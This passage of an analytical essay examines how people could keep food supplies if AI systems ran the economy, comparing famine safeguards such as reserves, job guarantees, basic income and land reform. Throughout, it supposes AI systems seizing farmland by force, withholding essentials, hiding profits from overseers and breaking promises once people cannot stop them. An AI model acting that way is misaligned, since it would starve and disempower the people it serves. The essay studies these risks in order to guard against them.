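Indoor farming would fail this test, because growing the country's food under lamps would take about seven times its electricity supply. Bacteria that feed on natural gas did best. Companies already grow them as animal feed, and heat treatment can make them safe for people to eat. Feeding everyone this way would use about 16 percent of the country's annual gas production and 6 percent of its electricity. It would also require more than 700 factories at about $750 million each, for a total of about $530 billion, or $1,600 a person.

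Time is a much tighter constraint than money. A disaster in September, just before the corn and soybean harvests, would leave enough stored food for about 22 months if people stopped feeding grain to animals and rationed themselves to 2,100 kilocalories a day. After a disaster in December, the stores would last almost 70 months. Engineers who drew up a schedule for the first full-size plant expected it to take about 50 months in normal conditions. Richards thinks an emergency effort could cut that to 29 months, or to 22 if somebody had built a similar plant before.

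Sugar made from wood could help fill the gap. Existing ethanol plants, breweries and paper mills could be converted to produce it, at about a seventh of what the bacteria plants would cost to build per tonne of yearly output. But sugar can safely provide only about a third of the diet. Richards estimates that wood sugar and extra fishing would make the September stores last 26 months. That is three months short of when a first plant built at emergency speed would be ready, but cutting rations by a tenth would make the food last until about month 29.

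Smaje (2026), in *How not to feed the world*, argues that the writer George Monbiot greatly underestimated the energy needed to replace farmed protein with bacteria. This is a strong objection to the hydrogen-fed bacteria that Monbiot promoted as an everyday food. It matters less in an emergency, when people would accept high energy use, and less for bacteria that get their energy from gas that already comes out of the ground.

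### A three-year budget for the United States

The two kinds of disaster can be compared by counting the months of full rations Americans would have over 36 months, starting in September. The figures for stores, fish, sugar and bacteria come from Richards. The farming columns assume that people plant 14 million hectares of corn by hand and with animals, and bring in two harvests. They leave out the corn standing in the fields at the start, which people might not be able to gather.

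| Months of full rations | No power, yields down 48% | No power, yields of a century ago | Power, but no farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored crops | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Stored animal products and slaughtered livestock | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Two harvests from 14 million hectares | 24 | 7 | 0 |
| Wood sugar and extra fish | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Bacteria, from month 29 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total, with 36 needed | 44 | 27 | 33 |

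The middle column could reach 36 if people planted more land, and the last could reach it with smaller rations. All three therefore depend more on organisation than on physical limits. They also hold only if the stored grain stays dry and somebody carries it from silos in Iowa to kitchens in New York, which would be very hard without fuel.

No column covers the loss of both power and farmland. People would then have at most 20 months of stored crops, followed by whatever they could fish or gather. They couldn't run bacteria plants without industry or farm by hand without fields.

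The United States is also close to the best case. Richards puts China's stores at 20 months and Indonesia's at 21, but Russia's at nine, Brazil's at six, India's, Pakistan's and Bangladesh's at four, and Nigeria's at three. These 2021 figures are low estimates because they count each crop just before its harvest, but even if the stores were twice as large, most of these countries would run out before a single plant could be built.

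### An opponent that also wants the land

So far nobody has competed with people for the fields or the gas. In Critch and Tsimerman's solar-panel scenario, people who tried to go back to farming would need the land they had just lost.

Farming by hand makes this competition harder to win because it takes more land to feed each person. If a solar company would pay $3,000 a hectare, the 420 square metres needed to feed one person at half of today's corn yield would rent for about $125 a year. At the yields of a century ago, one person would need 1,500 square metres. That would rent for about $450 a year, more than the $380 that an average adult in the poorer half of the world could draw from savings. At $30,000 a hectare, the two rents would be about $1,250 and $4,500. Someone who already owned the plot would pay no rent but would give up the same amount each year.

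Bacteria grown for food need very little land but a great deal of energy. People who fell back on them would have to compete with the data centres of an expanding AI economy to buy gas and electricity.

Land ownership could protect a smallholder under owner control, at least while courts enforced it. It would do much less under autonomous control if AI systems were willing to use force, because a field can't be hidden or moved. Scattered farms are somewhat harder to rob than central stores, as Soviet grain collectors found, but the collectors took grain from private barns too, and machines could search such barns with less effort than officials.

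Growing their own food would protect people best if AI systems broke down or stopped serving them. It would only delay the loss of their food supply if the systems kept trying to take the land.

### Keeping the ability to do without AI

Time can still be valuable. Gruetzemacher argues that governments will hesitate to shut down networks or power stations to stop a dangerous AI if they expect the shutdown to kill many of their own people. Secure food supplies would make them more willing to act, which might deter an AI from trying to take control. In Mohseni's terms, people with a fallback have a better disagreement point. Gruetzemacher also counts the loss of survival skills through long dependence as one way people could lose control without any AI having planned it.

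In December 2015, a cyber-attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, restoring it to everyone within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment was old enough to have manual switches and they knew how to use them. A newer grid with fewer staff might have taken longer to restore.

Some preparations cost little compared with the emergency. Richards estimates that building one bacteria plant in advance would save about six months on all the others, and that one plant would cost a little over $2 per American. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* estimates that protecting the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion, and rejects storing several years of food as too expensive. Governments have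 long kept smaller grain reserves.

Local production is a less certain safeguard. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 studies of how places might withstand global catastrophes, and found that growing enough food at home and avoiding single points of failure both helped. But even Australia, which did well against the widest range of disasters, would need trade. A district that eats only what it grows is safe from a distant software failure but exposed to every local drought, as Indian districts were before the railways. It is safer if it can both grow its own food and bring food in from elsewhere.

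Businesses have little reason to pay for any of this themselves. The flour mill that replaced staff costing 100 coins a month with AI costing 30 could keep a quarter of those staff to run the mill by hand a few days a month and train others if the AI failed. It would then spend 55 coins a month, still far less than before, but a rival that kept no staff would spend only 30 and could sell its flour for less. The mill with backup staff would survive only if customers paid extra for that protection, or if the law made every mill keep people who could run it by hand.

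## Safeguards that have prevented famine and whether they would still work

Few mill owners would pay for backup staff unless the law required it. Governments that kept people from starving also spent money that no business would, on wages during a drought or on grain that might never be needed. These measures worked under particular conditions, some of which an AI-run economy could remove. Hardly anyone has studied which ones, so most of the comparisons with AI below are inferences from the historical cases.

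### Paid work in a drought

Between 1970 and 1973 the Indian state of Maharashtra, home to about 50 million people, had three bad harvests in a row. By the third, farmers were growing less than half as much grain as in 1967–68, yet there was no famine. The rural death rate was 13.1 per thousand in 1973, slightly lower than in 1971.

The state government offered paid work to everyone who turned up. At the peak in May 1973, nearly five million people a day built roads, dug irrigation works or broke stone. The works provided about a billion days of employment over twelve months. The relief cost about 1.5 billion rupees in total, the price of roughly a million tonnes of grain. A day's pay bought a little less than a kilogram of grain.

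In Maharashtra, the government paid in cash and expected people to buy 12 kilograms of grain a month from state shops, but the shops had only two to four kilograms per person. Because poor people now had money, grain prices rose, and traders smuggled grain in from other states, although private trade across state borders was illegal. District officials who feared food riots let them. Judging by the gap between what households said they ate and what official channels supplied, the smugglers may have brought in as much as 2.5 million tonnes. In Wollo, by contrast, hungry people had no money, so traders had little reason to bring them food.

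Relief during the Bihar drought of 1966–67 depended much more on imported food and free kitchens, and labourers there bore far more of the shortage.

| Fall in the amount of grain people ate | Farm labourers | Farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Bihar, May 1967: worst-hit areas compared with least-hit areas | 44% | 22% |
| Maharashtra, 1972–73: ten worst-hit districts compared with 1967–68 | 21% | 17–18% |

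The rows are only roughly comparable, since one compares places and the other compares years, and Bihar had a worse food shortage. But in Maharashtra even farmers with plenty of land ate less to avoid selling their cattle. The labourers used their wages to buy some of the food that these farmers gave up.

Labourers also held the government to its promise. They surrounded officials' offices and stopped their jeeps to demand work, and politicians asked 696 questions about the drought in the state legislature in 1973 alone. *Maharashtra’s Employment Guarantee Scheme* traces the state's later job guarantee to this popular movement and argues that landed interests eventually took over the scheme.

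Much of the work was close to worthless. It left almost 30 million cubic metres of broken stone, which took years to use up. But hard labour for poor pay attracted mainly people who needed the money, so officials didn't have to judge who was poor enough to deserve help.

### A national job guarantee

In 2005 India passed a law promising every rural household 100 days of work a year. If a state couldn't provide work within 15 days, it owed the applicant an unemployment allowance. But The Pioneer's *Average MGNREGS workdays fell to 43 in FY26, lowest in decade* (2026) reports that the average household had received only 38 to 52 days a year since 2008–09. The economist Dreze (2016), in *India*, noted that the country now had permanent support it could expand in a drought, but found that officials no longer treated droughts as urgently as they once had.

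A new law replaced the guarantee on 1 July 2026, according to the Government of Meghalaya's *The Government of India Operationalizes Viksit Bharat* (2026). The bill as introduced, according to Rout's *The Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (2025), raises the promise to 125 days of work but makes most states pay 40 percent of the costs, whereas the central government used to pay all the wages. The bill also has the central government set an allocation for each state, and a state that spends more must pay the excess itself. It pauses work for up to 60 days a year in the busiest farming seasons.

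Suppose a state's allocation covers 100 million days of work at 300 rupees a day, and a drought doubles the number of days people ask for. The central government would have paid the extra 30 billion rupees in wages under the old law, but under the new one the state has to pay it, in a year when its tax revenue is probably falling.

The new scheme provided 76.7 million days of work in July, its first month, half as many as the old scheme provided in July 2025, according to Outlook India's *India's Rural Jobs Plunge Under New Scheme* (2026). The government replied that it had offered work to more than 98 percent of the households that asked. Officials quoted by Moneycontrol Hindi (2026) attributed the fall to the pause in work for sowing, delays in switching schemes and fewer labourers migrating. By 24 September the total had reached 316.9 million days, according to IANS's *Workers listed under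 VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026). The scheme therefore provided about 4.4 million days of work per calendar day after July, up from 2.5 million in July, so much of the initial fall may have been temporary.

According to PIB, the Indian government's press bureau, monitoring in several states also found machines doing work that the old employment scheme had meant for people. Better machines would make this kind of cheating more tempting.

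### Income without work

Governments and aid agencies can also give people money without asking them to work for it. In Somalia in 2011, the armed group al-Shabaab stopped the World Food Programme from distributing food in its territory, so agencies handed out more than $100 million in cash instead (Devereux, Sida and Nelis 2017, *Famine*). UN leaders first talked to merchants in Dubai to make sure there would be food to buy, and very little of the money was lost or diverted. In Ethiopia in 2015, cash was much less useful because the country was short of food and had to import it.

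A basic income would make such payments permanent and universal. Its advocates include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Giving all 8.2 billion people $3 a day, enough to reach the extreme poverty line, would cost about $9 trillion a year, or about 7.5 percent of world output if output is roughly $120 trillion. A much richer world could afford it easily.

The payment would have to rise with the price of essentials, because a basic income fixed in dollars could fail in the conditions that made people need it. A family of four would receive $4,380 a year. In the earlier example of wheat fields and solar panels, this would cover the grain bill of $980, but not the bills of $6,300 and $8,100 once power became more profitable.

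Critics of basic income usually object that recipients work less. In an American trial that Altman helped to fund, people who got $1,000 a month for three years worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. This is a real drawback while employers need workers, but it would hardly matter if machines did the work.

The economist Basu (2026) doubts that a basic income would be enough, because the few people who controlled the most capable AI could still have power over everyone else. Basu suggests a "universal basic share", which would limit how much of the world's wealth any person or small group could hold, but doesn't say what the limit should be. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine similarly argue that people should distrust any arrangement that leaves them powerless, even a comfortable one. They want developers to build technology that keeps ordinary people economically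 relevant.

Public works depend on useful labour less than it might seem, since Maharashtra's government paid millions of people for work of little value. But it expected to pay them only until the rains returned and farms could employ them again. People who had lost their jobs to machines might need support for life. And if nearly everyone had lost their wages, there would be little point in making people break stones to prove their need.

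Maharashtra's worksites also helped by bringing together thousands of people, who could protest if officials cut their pay. Recipients of a basic income paid by phone would have to organise in some other way.

### Grain stores and rations

In the eighteenth century, officials of China's Qing dynasty kept public granaries in most counties. They usually sold about 30 percent of the grain each spring, when prices were high, and bought more after the harvest. This steadied prices and kept the grain from rotting. When drought struck the region around Beijing in 1743, officials kept about two million people alive for eight months, mostly with grain from outside the drought area.

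The granaries probably never held more than a few weeks' food for the whole empire. They worked because most harvest failures were local and the next harvest could refill the stores. By the 1870s, after decades of rebellion and money shortages, many were empty, and a drought in northern China killed around ten million people.

India's public distribution system is larger. A 2013 law entitles about two-thirds of the population to cheap grain, which has been free since 2023. Most recipients get 5 kilograms each a month, a little over a quarter of the calories a person needs. Supplying these rations to 800 million people takes about 4 million tonnes a month, and the government aims to hold 41 million tonnes each July, about ten months' supply. At half a kilogram a day for all 1.45 billion Indians, the same stock would last about eight weeks.

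Rationing shares out whatever food there is. In the invented district that illustrated the Bengal famine, a war boom, a poor harvest and hoarding by townspeople left each labourer's household with 42.5 kilograms of rice, when it needed 60. If officials had divided the district's 7,125 kilograms equally among its hundred households, each would have had 71.25. A labourer's household could have paid for that with its 75 coins at the old price of one coin a kilogram. But officials would have had to obtain the rice and stop people selling it privately for more. Britain did both well enough to ration food from 1940 to 1954, helped by most people's trust in the government.

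### Reserves outside AI control

A grain reserve protects people from an AI system only if they can use it without that system. They need keys to the warehouse, lorries that a person can drive, and a record of how much each person is due. If software decides when the warehouse opens, the reserve fails at the same time as the food supply it is meant to replace.

A country might get all its food from AI-run farms, be able to replace 30% of it at once and need two years to replace the rest. For that country, the formula for supply cut-offs gives a reserve of about 17 months of normal consumption, far more than India's eight weeks. The country could use the reserve only once if the AI systems, or their owners, refused to sell the grain to refill it. Qing officials and the Indian government could always refill their reserves by buying from farmers who needed the money.

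A smaller reserve could still be valuable because, as Gruetzemacher argued, governments that can feed their people will be more willing to shut down dangerous systems. Fuel stocks could serve the same purpose. The equivalent for electricity is spare equipment and people who can run the grid by hand.

Rationing electricity may be easier, and Texas has already begun. A 2025 state law requires large new users of power, such as data centres that draw 75 megawatts or more, to cut their demand when the grid operator orders it in an emergency. Extending this rule to ordinary shortages would give households first claim on electricity, however much a data centre could pay. If owners control the AI systems, the rule needs only a government willing to enforce it, but an AI system that ran the grid for its own purposes could ignore it.

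### Warnings that came in time and went unheeded

British officials in India drew up Famine Codes in the 1880s that defined stages of scarcity by signs such as low crop yields and rapid price rises. The codes also set out what officials should do at each stage.

Modern famine monitors have better data but less control over the response. In Somalia they had warned of a crisis since late 2010, but according to Devereux and colleagues, foreign governments did not react seriously until the UN declared a famine in mid-2011. By then it was too late to prevent many of the deaths. About 133,000 young children died, just over half of all deaths. Al-Shabaab had kept out major aid organisations. The United States, until then the largest food donor, had restricted where agencies could work because it feared feeding the group's fighters.

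Devereux and colleagues also describe how Botswana, Kenya and Zimbabwe avoided famine in the 1980s and 1990s while Ethiopia, Somalia, Sudan and North Korea did not. The first three were on good terms with Western donors and got food promptly. How quickly help came often depended more on relations between governments than on the severity of the hunger. There is some sign of improvement, since an early response may have prevented the worst in South Sudan in 2017. But preparations triggered by forecasts received only 1 percent of international humanitarian aid in 2025, according to *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026).

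Machefer and colleagues used data from 80 countries to forecast hunger three, six and nine months ahead. On a scale where 1 means predicting every crisis with no false alarms, their best model scored up to 0.87 in districts where conditions varied over time. It did best where crises were common. One of their models scored only about 0.43 in Nigeria, despite plenty of data, because crises there were rarer. Forecasts of more severe "emergency" hunger, or of a district entering crisis, were too inaccurate to be useful.

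The predictors of hunger also differ from its causes. High food prices were the best predictor, but the price level had no detectable effect of its own. A sharp rise in deadly conflict added about five percentage points to the chance of a crisis three months later, yet the forecasts gave such events little weight. A first-time event, such as a country losing most of its jobs to AI, would be especially hard to predict because there would be no earlier cases to train a model on.

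### Tracking how much AI still needs people

Mohseni advises people to monitor how much AI depends on them, as well as how capable it is. This would involve tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still requires human work. If people knew this, they could act while they still had leverage.

It is difficult to measure how much production depends on human workers, because a short test would make them seem less necessary than they are. Suppose a power station delivers 1,000 megawatt-hours a day with its human crew and 900 in the first week after they leave. It would seem 90 percent independent of them. But then the filters clog and the spare parts run out, and by the third month it delivers only 300.

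The share of jobs automated can also overstate how much leverage people have lost. Machines might do 99 of the 100 jobs in a supply chain and still depend entirely on people if nothing runs without the hundredth. People would keep nearly all their leverage until machines could do that last job, then lose it at once. Useful monitoring would therefore track the jobs that production can't run without and research that might soon automate them.

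In Somalia, people who knew of the danger did not act, and better measurement wouldn't solve that problem. Ethiopia and Kenya have partly solved it with safety nets that enroll more people and pay more in bad years. The equivalent for AI might be a law that automatically starts or raises payments when labour's share of income falls below a set level. Such a law would work under owner control if the state could still tax the owners. Under delegated control, people would also have to collect the figures themselves, since they could hardly rely on a warning from the system they were trying to check.

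### Land reform

In Bangladesh in 1974, households with almost no land were far more likely to end up at soup kitchens than those with a few acres. Redistributing land gives people an asset that can feed them when their wages no longer buy enough food.

Taiwan carried out one of the most thorough land reforms. In 1953 its government bought most of the land that landlords rented out beyond about three hectares of paddy and sold it to the tenants, who paid in installments over ten years. It paid the landlords 70 percent in bonds and 30 percent in shares of state-owned companies. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from over 40 percent to under 20 percent.

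The Nationalist government could do this partly because it had fled from mainland China and its leaders owned little land in Taiwan. It also feared a communist revolution like the one that had just defeated it. A government whose members owned shares in the AI companies, or that relied on those companies for money, would find it harder to take a stake in them.

Owning land did not protect China's peasants for long, because nobody could stop the state from taking it back. The Communist government had given land to some 300 million people by the early 1950s, but it merged their farms into collectives within a few years, before the great famine.

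### Public funds

Alaska's voters amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals into a permanent fund. Residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982, and each got $1,000 in 2025. But in 2016, after oil revenue fell, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and a year later the state's supreme court upheld the decision. The constitution protects the fund's capital from politicians but lets them decide how much residents receive.

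Norway's fund pays for public services instead of dividends. It holds about $300,000 per Norwegian, and a guideline limits spending to about 3 percent of the fund a year, or roughly $9,000 per person. A fund with the same rule would need about $300 trillion to pay everyone on Earth $3 a day, far more than AI companies are worth today.

A stake in AI companies could still be a good hedge, because it would be worth most in the future where people had the greatest need for it. If the companies' profits grew to 30 percent of an economy the size of today's, they would total $36 trillion a year, and a quarter of that would pay for the $3 a day. But the countries where the companies are based could most easily take such a stake, and their governments would have little reason to share it with other countries.

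Existing schemes are much smaller. Under a 2025 American law, each child born between 2025 and 2028 gets $1,000 in a fund that tracks American shares. At an annual return of 5 percent, that would grow to about $2,400 by the age of 18 and then yield $120 a year. In 2021 Altman proposed a much larger scheme, funded by a yearly tax of 2.5 percent on the value of large companies, payable in shares, and on the value of private land. He estimated that after a decade it could pay each American adult about $13,500 a year.

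Taxing land as well as companies makes sense, because a claim on land protects people from rising rents more directly than shares do. In the wheat and solar example, a tonne of wheat costs (*c* + *R*)/*y*, the farming cost and rent of a hectare divided by its yield. A family that needs *q* tonnes uses *q*/*y* hectares. If it also receives the rent on that much land, it pays *q*(*c* + *R*)/*y* for wheat and gets back *qR*/*y*, so its net cost is *qc*/*y* whatever the rent.

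A family of four needs about 1.06 tonnes of grain a year. If it owns enough land to grow that much and rents the land out, a rise in rent from $300 to $3,000 a hectare adds about $715 to both its grain bill and its income. At any rent, it needs only about $185 a year from other sources to buy its grain. A public land fund could give every family a claim to the rent from that much land without making anyone farm. This would fully protect families only against rising land costs, and somebody must still choose to grow wheat, so people would also need reserved farmland or the right to demand payment in grain.

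All of these claims depend on courts that the owners of AI have to obey. Under delegated control, the public might own most of the shares and still be unable to tell whether the software running the companies had moved the profits elsewhere. If AI systems took full control of production, a share certificate or a land title would have value only to the extent that those systems chose to honour it.

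### Food as a legal right

Most countries have ratified a 1966 treaty that recognises a right to food, but few hungry people could use it in court. India came closest to making the right enforceable. In 2001 campaigners sued the government because people were going hungry in drought-hit Rajasthan while public warehouses held tens of millions of tonnes of grain. The Supreme Court ordered states to serve cooked lunches in primary schools and turned several food programmes into legal entitlements. It also appointed commissioners to check that officials complied.

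The judges' orders worked as well as they did because the grain existed and officials generally obey the court. In Sen's terms, the orders turned something closer to a gift into an entitlement. Devereux and colleagues call the wider arrangement an "anti-famine political contract", in which a state accepts a duty to prevent famine and citizens can hold it to account. They note that democracy helps but may not be enough, especially where institutions are new and money is short.

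Rules about starvation in war have a worse record. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions bans starving civilians as a method of warfare. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty made it a war crime in wars between states. The UN Security Council condemned the practice in 2018, and in 2019 the court's members agreed to extend the crime to civil wars, though only for countries that ratify the change. The famines in Gaza and Sudan came afterwards, and by the end of 2025 no international court had convicted anyone of the crime. The court has no police force and relies on governments to arrest suspects.

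An equivalent rule for AI would forbid owners and AI systems from withholding essentials from people who depend on them. Many countries already limit when electricity companies can disconnect households in winter. Such a rule could restrain an AI company that has customers and property within a court's reach. It would do little to restrain a company with its own power supply and automated guards, just as the Geneva Conventions do little to restrain an army that expects to win.

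### Promises made while people can still refuse

Mohseni therefore wants people to settle the terms early. Suppose people now receive 50 units of output and AI systems keep 100, and people can still halt the development of more independent systems. If they let it continue, total output will rise to 600, but the AI systems will then be able to dictate terms and will leave people 30. People who foresee this will halt development, although both sides would be better off if it continued and people received 80. The AI systems could promise people 80, but would have no reason to keep the promise once people could no longer stop them.

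If a commitment really bound the AI, halting would be unnecessary in this example. Mohseni points out that the AI may later outthink whoever enforces the commitment.

Under the windfall clause, a proposal that researchers in Oxford published in 2020, AI companies would pledge in advance to give away part of any extremely large profit. Suppose a company pledged a fifth of its profit above 1 percent of world output. If it made a profit of $3 trillion in a year when world output was $120 trillion, it would owe $360 billion, or about $44 for each person on Earth. Companies might agree because they are unlikely ever to have to pay, but for the same reason they might resist paying if the pledge came due.

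Kulveit and colleagues recommend requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of property, and taxing AI revenue to support people. A ban on AI systems owning farmland would directly address the danger that they outbid people for it. But a country with these measures may grow more slowly than one without them, so governments would probably have to agree on them together. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a convincing plan for the whole problem.

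Mohseni also advises people to keep their ability to penalize AI. Control of computing may protect only the people who hold it, so an agreement to feed everyone would be safer if several groups could each enforce it.

Law can't remove the need for alignment under autonomous control. Mohseni argues that if people have lost all leverage, a law can bind an AI only if another AI enforces it or a constraint inside the AI makes it comply. In the first case, people depend on whether the enforcer cares about them, and the second is a form of alignment. A constitution might help people design that constraint, but it couldn't replace it.

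The table lists the conditions under which each safeguard seems likely to work. These are judgments based on the historical cases and Mohseni's argument, because nobody has tested the safeguards in an economy that runs without people.

| Safeguard | Owner control | Delegated control | Autonomous control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed income | Works if the state can tax owners and payments rise with the price of essentials | Works if people can overrule software that stops a payment | Works only if AI systems keep selling essentials to people |
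| Stocks and rationing | Cover a temporary cut-off if owners will sell grain to refill the stores | Most useful here, because people can eat while they regain control | Buy some months if people can defend the stores |
| Early warning | Works if those in charge lose something by ignoring it | Works if people collect the figures independently | Useful only before people lose their leverage |
| Public ownership | Strong while courts can enforce claims, and strongest for land | Weak if people can't trace the profits | Worth only what AI systems choose to honour |
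| Binding rules | As strong as the voters and courts behind them | Need inspectors who understand the systems | Need an aligned enforcer or a constraint inside the AI |
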